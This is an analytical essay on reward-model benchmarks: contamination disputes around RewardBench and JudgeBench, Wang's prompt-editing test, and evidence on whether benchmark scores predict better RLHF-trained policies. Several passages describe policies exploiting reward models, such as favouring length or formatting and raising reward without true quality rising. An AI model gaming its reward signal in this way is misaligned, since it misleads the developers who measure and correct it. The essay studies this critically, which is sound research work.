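NVIDIA's team learned of its 42 overlapping prompts from RewardBench's maintainer after submitting its paper. The team noted that the definition of overlap is loose, since two prompts can share an opening such as "I want you to act as a novelist" and then ask for different things. When the team retrained without the 42 prompts, the model's pre-ExPO score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. If ExPO had again added 0.4 points, the final model would have scored 93.7, just below Skywork's original 93.8.

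Skywork's gain of 0.5 points and NVIDIA's loss of 0.4 are both small enough to be chance, so neither is strong evidence about the effect of overlap. One reason to expect a small effect is that only the prompts overlapped. The responses in the training data came from different models, so a reward model could not memorise which of RewardBench's responses was correct. Training on the same maths problems might still have raised its score. Overlap does not explain Skywork's lead on Chat-Hard, where the retrained 27B model scored 89.9, still 4.2 points ahead of NVIDIA's.

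### Wang's case against closed training data

By July 2025, Wang also doubted the newer benchmarks. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Wang, 2025) examined the best Skywork-Reward-V2 model, an 8B Llama model trained partly on pairs that Skywork had first discarded and then reused with the preference reversed. The model had raised the best score from 86 to 96 on RM-Bench, which separates style from correctness, and Wang at first wondered whether reward modelling was solved.

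He was suspicious for several reasons. The model did extremely well on all seven benchmarks, although scores on some of them barely correlate with each other. It roughly matched OpenAI's o3-mini-high on JudgeBench, which has difficult reasoning questions. o3-mini-high generates thousands of tokens before answering, while the reward model does about as much computation as it takes to generate a single token. The paper he read included no test of the model in RLHF, and Skywork had no plans to release the data, so outsiders could not check it for overlap.

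Wang also thought the Llama base model might itself have seen test material, because Skywork's Llama model beat its Qwen model by 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench after training on "the exact same preference data". But those gaps match the Llama model trained with the extra pairs. Skywork's table gives smaller gaps of 10.2 and 6.6 points for the two models that did share their data, so this argument was weaker than he made it.

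Wang then devised an indirect test. JudgeBench has 154 knowledge questions whose prompts end with an instruction to repeat the answer's letter five times, as in "KKKKK". The instruction only makes answers easier to extract. Wang deleted it from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses, then scored everything again. A model that judges the content should do about as well as before.

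| Skywork model | Original | Edited | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 Llama 8B, with extra pairs | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2 Llama 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2 Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| 2024 Llama 8B, version 0.1 | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| 2024 Llama 8B, version 0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

Wang concluded that the top model was substantially more overfitted to these questions than the others. The version 0.1 model came out in September 2024, before JudgeBench, and lost 5.5 points. A drop of about 5 points therefore probably doesn't indicate overfitting, and only the extra 8 points or so need explaining.

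The top model got 21 fewer questions right after the edit, and its closest relative got 7 fewer. If the two changes are independent, that gap of 14 questions is at most 2.8 standard errors, which is suggestive evidence that the top model had seen the benchmark. But if the wrong responses more often got the repetition wrong, a model that was better at checking instructions could also lose more from the edit without having seen the benchmark.

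Wang himself called the test "certainly not a perfect design" and wrote that the model "possibly (but not definitively)" gamed the benchmark. He also had a stake in the outcome because he had led the work on NVIDIA's rival models, whose training data is public.

Wang's larger argument was about incentives, and it holds whether or not Skywork did anything wrong. Anyone can inspect the data behind a fully open model, so its developers have little to gain from training on test questions. Developers who publish only the weights are much less likely to be caught if they do. If the leaderboard treats both alike, developers benefit from keeping their data private, and careful open developers may give up. Wang compared this to the economist George Akerlof's market for used cars, in which buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones and sellers of good cars leave. Developers could also avoid Lambert's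 contamination flag by keeping their data private.

Wang proposed three remedies:

- Leaderboards could label each model as open-source, open-weight or closed.
- Some benchmarks could keep their questions private, as Scale AI's SEAL leaderboard does.
- Evaluators could train the same policy with each reward model and compare the results, which would be harder to game but expensive.

A later version of the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper addresses contamination in a section that doesn't mention Wang. Skywork had originally removed any training example that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark prompt. In a stricter check, Liu and colleagues searched both prompts and responses for shared sequences of 5 to 13 words, then had a large Qwen model decide which matches were real. The model found none. This result makes it less likely that the training data contained copied test questions, including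 the multiple-choice questions with shuffled options that Wang had worried about. But the check is less able to detect thorough paraphrases, and it relies on one language model's judgment of data that outsiders could not inspect.

### RewardBench 2

Lambert's second version arrived in June 2025. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe a set of 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished messages from real users of a chatbot. The team checked the prompts against 20 common tests of language models and found no overlap. The final score is the plain average of six categories:

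| Category | Prompts | What the model must recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The response without factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | The response that obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Maths | 183 | The correct solution |
| Safety | 450 | The response that complies or refuses appropriately |
| Focus | 495 | The response that answers the actual question |
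| Ties | 102 | All the correct answers, where there are several |

In every category but Ties, the model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. A typical Ties question asks the model to name a colour of the rainbow. The model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers.

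Scores on RewardBench 2 are about 20 points lower than on the original. Part of the drop occurs because a model must rank the right response above three wrong ones instead of one. A model that prefers the right response to any given wrong one 94% of the time would rank it above all three only 83% of the time (0.94³) if its errors were independent. In practice, errors cluster on hard prompts, so the effect is smaller.

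Wang was disappointed with the new benchmark. In *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* he attributed a large part of the drop in scores to the instruction-following category, whose constraints he thought were rarely useful in practice. Skywork's original 27B model fell from 93.8 to 75.8 but would have scored 82.8 without that category, which partly supports his explanation. He also objected that only language models had labeled some categories, and found a factuality example whose supposedly correct response broke the prompt's instructions. He found it hard to believe that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro 23rd, but that complaint seems to be out of date, since the paper's current table has Pro ahead, 79.5 to 77.7.

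The new benchmark gives developers more room to improve, but it is less precise. With fewer prompts and more middling accuracies, the standard error for Skywork's 27B model is about 1.1 points, twice as large as on RewardBench. The gap between that model and NVIDIA's 70B is again too small to mean much:

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 90.4 | 66.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 75.8 |
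| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 93.9 | 76.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, retrained | 94.3 | 75.3 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0 | 72.5 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B, with extra pairs | 97.8 | 86.5 |

ArmoRM is behind on both tests, and the newest Skywork model is ahead on both. But among models that scored between 93.8 and 95.1 on RewardBench, a higher score did not go with a higher score on the new test. LDL-Reward, another 27B model based on Gemma, beat NVIDIA's model by 1.1 points on RewardBench but lost to it by 4.2 on the new test.

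Malik and colleagues trained a large set of reward models and found that scores on the two benchmarks correlated more closely for their own models than for other developers'. They took this as a sign of possible "metric capture", meaning that outside developers may have optimised for the first RewardBench in ways that did not carry over to the second. This fits what NVIDIA and Skywork reported about their own methods. The weaker correlation could also arise because the outside models were more varied, or because so many of them had nearly the same score on the first benchmark.

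The highest RewardBench 2 score in either team's paper is 86.5, achieved by the Skywork model that Wang suspected. The papers' comparisons cover models from 2025, including language models used as judges, so they don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. Most of the benchmark's prompts were unpublished until a month before Skywork released its model, so memorised test questions are unlikely to explain the score or the model's 2.4-point lead over its sister model trained without the extra pairs. Even if the model had overfitted to JudgeBench's template, much of its strength was probably real.

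## Does a higher benchmark score lead to a better trained model?

A higher benchmark score usually helps when a reward model only has to pick the best of several finished responses. The evidence is weaker when developers train a policy against the reward model. In NVIDIA's experiments, the higher-scoring reward model produced the better policy, but changing the training algorithm made almost three times as much difference. When people voted on policies trained with nine different reward models, the policy trained with NVIDIA's 340B model did no better than the model it started from.

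### NVIDIA's own comparison

In the first HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 70B policy on about 100,000 conversations, then trained it further with their 88.8-point reward model. One of their tests was Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, more than half of them about code. A GPT-4 model compares the policy's answers with those of an older GPT-4, and the score is the policy's win rate.

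PPO with the reward model barely changed the policy's score, from 39.6 to 39.9, with a margin of error of about 2 points. DPO on pairs that the reward model had chosen from the policy's own responses gave 42.5, but DPO on the human-rated pairs alone had already reached 41.8. PPO also lowered the policy's score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual correctness, from 0.60 to 0.56. The team suspected this was because its training prompts had too few multiple-choice questions.

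A weaker policy gained much more. The team fine-tuned another copy of Llama 3 70B on Open Assistant data only, then applied SteerLM, in which the reward model rates the training responses and the policy learns to write responses that match a requested rating. Its Arena Hard score rose from 9.8 to 19.2, while the same method left the stronger policy's score unchanged within the margin of error.

In the October paper, Wang and colleagues started from a better policy, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and compared two reward models directly. The table adds two tests with GPT-4 judges. MT-Bench grades answers from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects its win rate for answer length.

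| Training | Reward model's RewardBench score | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| DPO on human preferences | – | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 | 1,502 |
| PPO | 88.8 | 8.71 | 38.2 | 49.3 | 1,506 |
| PPO | 94.1 | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 94.1 | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

The two PPO rows are the best evidence that a reward model with a higher RewardBench score trains a better policy. The policies differ by 9.3 points on Arena Hard, and their 95% confidence intervals (47.2 to 51.7 and 55.7 to 61.1) don't overlap. Training with the weaker reward model made the policy worse. Training with the stronger one may not have improved it, since the confidence intervals for its score of 58.6 and the starting score of 55.7 overlap. The two policies scored almost the same on MT-Bench, though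 the team also used MT-Bench to choose which saved version of each policy to report.

The reward models differ in base model, training data and loss function as well as accuracy. The team also ran a second round of PPO with the stronger one, a step that did not help with the weaker one. Because the RewardBench score is only one of these differences, the result supports the October recipe as a whole over the June recipe.

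### The algorithm mattered more

With the same reward model, which scored 94.1 on RewardBench, REINFORCE reached 85.0 on Arena Hard, 26.4 points above PPO. This was the highest Arena Hard score at the time, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 79. Judged by the PPO run alone, the reward model would have seemed nearly useless for improving this policy.

The team attributes the difference to PPO's critic, which can be biased and unstable, while REINFORCE's average over other responses is an unbiased estimate of the expected score. REINFORCE did reach a higher reward during training, but it also sampled four times as many responses per step, so the critic may not explain the whole difference.

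Answers grew 27% longer under REINFORCE. Across the five rows of the table, the Arena Hard score almost always rises with length, so the judge may have been rewarding length. But length can't explain the whole gain, because AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rate also rose, by 19.5 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 79.2 on Arena Hard with answers shorter than the starting model's. Correcting for length doesn't remove the effect of headings, lists and other formatting, though, and this reward model did slightly worse than chance on RM-Bench when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. REINFORCE may well have passed some of this preference for elaborate answers on to the policy.

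Scores on tests with fixed answers changed much less. General knowledge (MMLU) went from 82.2 to 82.4, school maths (GSM8K) from 91.6 to 90.9 and coding (HumanEval) from 80.5 to 83.5. The training therefore didn't damage what the model already knew. These small changes also suggest that most of the 29-point gain on Arena Hard came from how the policy explained and presented its answers. Wang and colleagues warned that the GPT-4 judge was probably weaker than the best models it was grading.

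### When people voted

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) at UC Berkeley trained the same policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with each of nine popular reward models and had people judge the results. Benchmarks are meant to save developers from having to run this experiment.

For each of 8,000 prompts, the policy generated 16 responses. Each reward model scored them, and the one it scored highest became the preferred response in a training pair. The team chose the rank of the rejected response at random and used the same draw for all nine reward models. They then trained one policy per reward model with DPO and put the policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Over six days in September 2024, they collected 12,190 votes, about 2,000 comparisons per model.

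Four of the reward models were ArmoRM, NVIDIA's 340B model and Skywork's first two:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Correctness | Agreement with voters | Trained policy's Arena score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 90.8 | 0.61 | 60.6% | 1189 (1181–1198) |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0 | 0.61 | 59.3% | 1172 (1163–1180) |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 0.61 | 62.4% | 1176 (1166–1185) |
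| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 0.56 | 56.6% | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| No training | – | – | – | 1178 (1168–1187) |

Of the four reward models, ArmoRM has the lowest RewardBench score but produced the best policy. The other three produced policies that voters could not distinguish from the starting model. Useful training was possible, since another reward model, Athene-RM-70B, raised the same starting model's score to 1216. That 38-point gain means winning about 55% of votes against the starting model, and it closed three quarters of the gap to Llama 3.1 70B. Frick and colleagues found that, across the top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with how people ranked the trained policies.

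The scores in the correctness column come from Preference Proxy Evaluations, the benchmark the team built alongside the experiment. They show how often a reward model prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one when the same language model wrote both, on questions in knowledge, science, maths, code and instruction following. Three of the four models tie at 0.61, although one of them is over 40 times larger than the others. NVIDIA's model was the best of the four at instruction following (0.63) but did no better than guessing on code (0.49).

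Voters' preference for long answers may partly explain NVIDIA's poor result. Always picking the longer response matched Chatbot Arena users' choices 59.8% of the time, slightly more often than the 340B model did. But when users had preferred the shorter response, the 340B model matched their choice 62.7% of the time, more than any other reward model or language-model judge in the comparison. Length affects its scores relatively little, which helps it on RM-Bench but lowers its agreement with these voters.

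The negative correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. With only nine reward models, a correlation must be above about 0.67 or below about -0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The team also picked reward models that already did well on RewardBench, so the comparison can't show whether replacing a bad reward model with a decent one helps. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the result may not carry over to PPO or REINFORCE, as the paper acknowledges.

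The same small sample limits the team's case for its own benchmark. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 with the votes, but they could choose from 12 metrics and 12 subject areas, and with nine data points some combinations would fit well by chance. The two Athene reward models, which produced the best policies, also share developers with the benchmark. The paper found that a reward model's scores in its worst subjects predicted the outcome better than its average did. That finding makes good sense despite these problems, because a policy in training can exploit whatever its reward model judges badly.

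### Picking a response is easier than training a policy

RewardBench's developers tested RewardBench 2 against both uses. For best-of-N sampling, Malik and colleagues used one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of the responses it selected was 0.87. The benchmark clearly separates good selectors from bad ones, but because the 113 models ranged from poor to excellent, this result doesn't show that a one-point lead near the top matters.

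The results were different with PPO. The team trained the same policy with 17 reward models and averaged its results over nine tests. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1. The lowest-scoring reward models gave worse results, but every reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 raised the policy's average to about 60. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which was trained directly on the same preference data, scored 60.3.

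Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than that. The policy often failed to improve when the reward model had started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. The mismatch is surprisingly small, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct start from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on Skywork's data and the PPO prompts came from Tulu's. Malik and colleagues changed the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, but the gap remained. Other benchmarks also failed to predict it. The researchers advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own policy, instead of downloading the finished model.

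NVIDIA's PPO comparison has this complication. The reward model that scored 94.1 and the policy both started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, while the reward model that scored 88.8 started from an older Llama. Some of the nine-point difference on Arena Hard may come from the closer match. A mismatch could also have hurt the 340B model in the Chatbot Arena experiment, where the policy was a Llama. But Skywork's Llama-based reward model did no better there.

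### How a perfectly accurate reward model can fail

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores. If a reward model ranks every response correctly, the highest-scoring response is the best one available, however small the margin. PPO and REINFORCE also use the size of the differences between scores, which accuracy doesn't measure. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyzed the consequences of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*.

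Suppose a policy writes one of two responses to a prompt, a good one and a mediocre one, each half the time. Reward model A scores them 1 and 0. Reward model B scores them 1 and 0.98. Both have perfect accuracy. Training adjusts the log-odds of the good response, and the slope of the expected reward is

slope = p × (1 − p) × (score of good − score of mediocre)

where p is the probability of the good response. At p = 0.5 the slope is 0.25 for A and 0.005 for B. After one step with a learning rate of 1, A has raised the probability of the good response from 50% to 56.2%, and B has raised it to 50.1%.

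Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the average squared distance between the scores of the policy's responses and their mean, which is 0.25 for A and 0.0001 for B. They prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3), so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound holds for any measure of quality, including the true quality that the reward model is meant to approximate.

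One fix is to multiply B's scores by 50. The gap becomes 1, the variance grows by a factor of 50² = 2,500, and a policy trained with B now learns exactly as fast as one trained with A. If training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, that penalty also becomes 50 times weaker relative to the scores, unless the developer raises it to match.

Rescaling no longer fixes the problem once the reward models also score other responses. Suppose both models give gibberish a score of −1, and the policy almost never writes gibberish. Multiplying B's scores by 50 also widens the gap between mediocre responses and gibberish, to 99, so nearly all of B's range still goes to a distinction the policy doesn't need. For this reason, Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing variances. NVIDIA's team did something similar in its first PPO runs, subtracting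 the mean score of the HelpSteer2 responses and dividing by their standard deviation. The wide range of the 94.1 model's scores is therefore weak evidence of how well it separates a particular policy's responses.

To test the theory, the team needed to know the true quality of every response, so it treated ArmoRM's scores as the truth. It then trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses by other models. It made one more reward model by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. The policy was Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model.

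| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, even ArmoRM improved the policy more slowly than one of its imperfect imitations, although improvement was measured by ArmoRM's own scores. After one pass, the policy's true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation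 is largely due to the squeezed model, which the team built to make the point, and there were only a handful of reward models. Accuracy also mattered more as training went on, because policies trained with the imitations stopped improving earlier and sometimes got worse.

The last column of the table shows the kind of accuracy that RewardBench measures, because RewardBench's responses come from many models and none come from the policy that a developer plans to train. A reward model can improve on this measure while getting worse at judging that policy's responses. In this experiment, reward models that were accurate only on other models' responses trained the policy poorly and tended to reward bad answers.

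Razin and colleagues also trained several small policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. Which reward model worked best depended on the policy. The lowest-scoring model had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but the true quality of the responses did not rise to match. Higher variance speeds up learning whether or not the reward reflects true quality.

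### Some wrong rankings do no harm

In a follow-up paper, some of the same researchers questioned whether every ranking error should count equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) showed that a policy can get stuck on mediocre responses even when every score is correct.

In a simple setting, training pushes each response up or down by its probability times the difference between its score and the policy's average score. Suppose a policy writes an excellent response (score 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (0.8) 30% of the time and bad ones (−1) otherwise. The average score is −0.44, so the push is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the excellent response and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 for the mediocre one, about 26 times as much. The policy soon writes the mediocre response almost every time. By then the average is close to 0.8, the excellent response is even rarer, and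 training barely pushes the policy towards it. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre response −1 would avoid this problem, because training would push up only the excellent response.

The trap also appears in real training. Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to satisfy two constraints at once, giving half the reward for each. When one constraint was much easier than the other, the model sometimes learned only the easier one. It could learn both when they rewarded it only for satisfying the two together.

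The researchers used this analysis to propose a harm-aware accuracy. It doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse response still scores below the policy's average on that prompt, because training will usually make that response rarer. For example, if the average is 2 and the better response scores 1, a worse response that scores 1.5 is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under the new measure. A worse response that scores 2.5 is an error under both. The measure requires sample responses from the policy, so a public leaderboard could not publish one score that suits every policy.

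They tested harm-aware accuracy with 13 reward models, chosen for their wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. ArmoRM again served as the ground truth, which could favour reward models that score responses similarly, but the trends were similar when a GPT model evaluated the policies instead. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.
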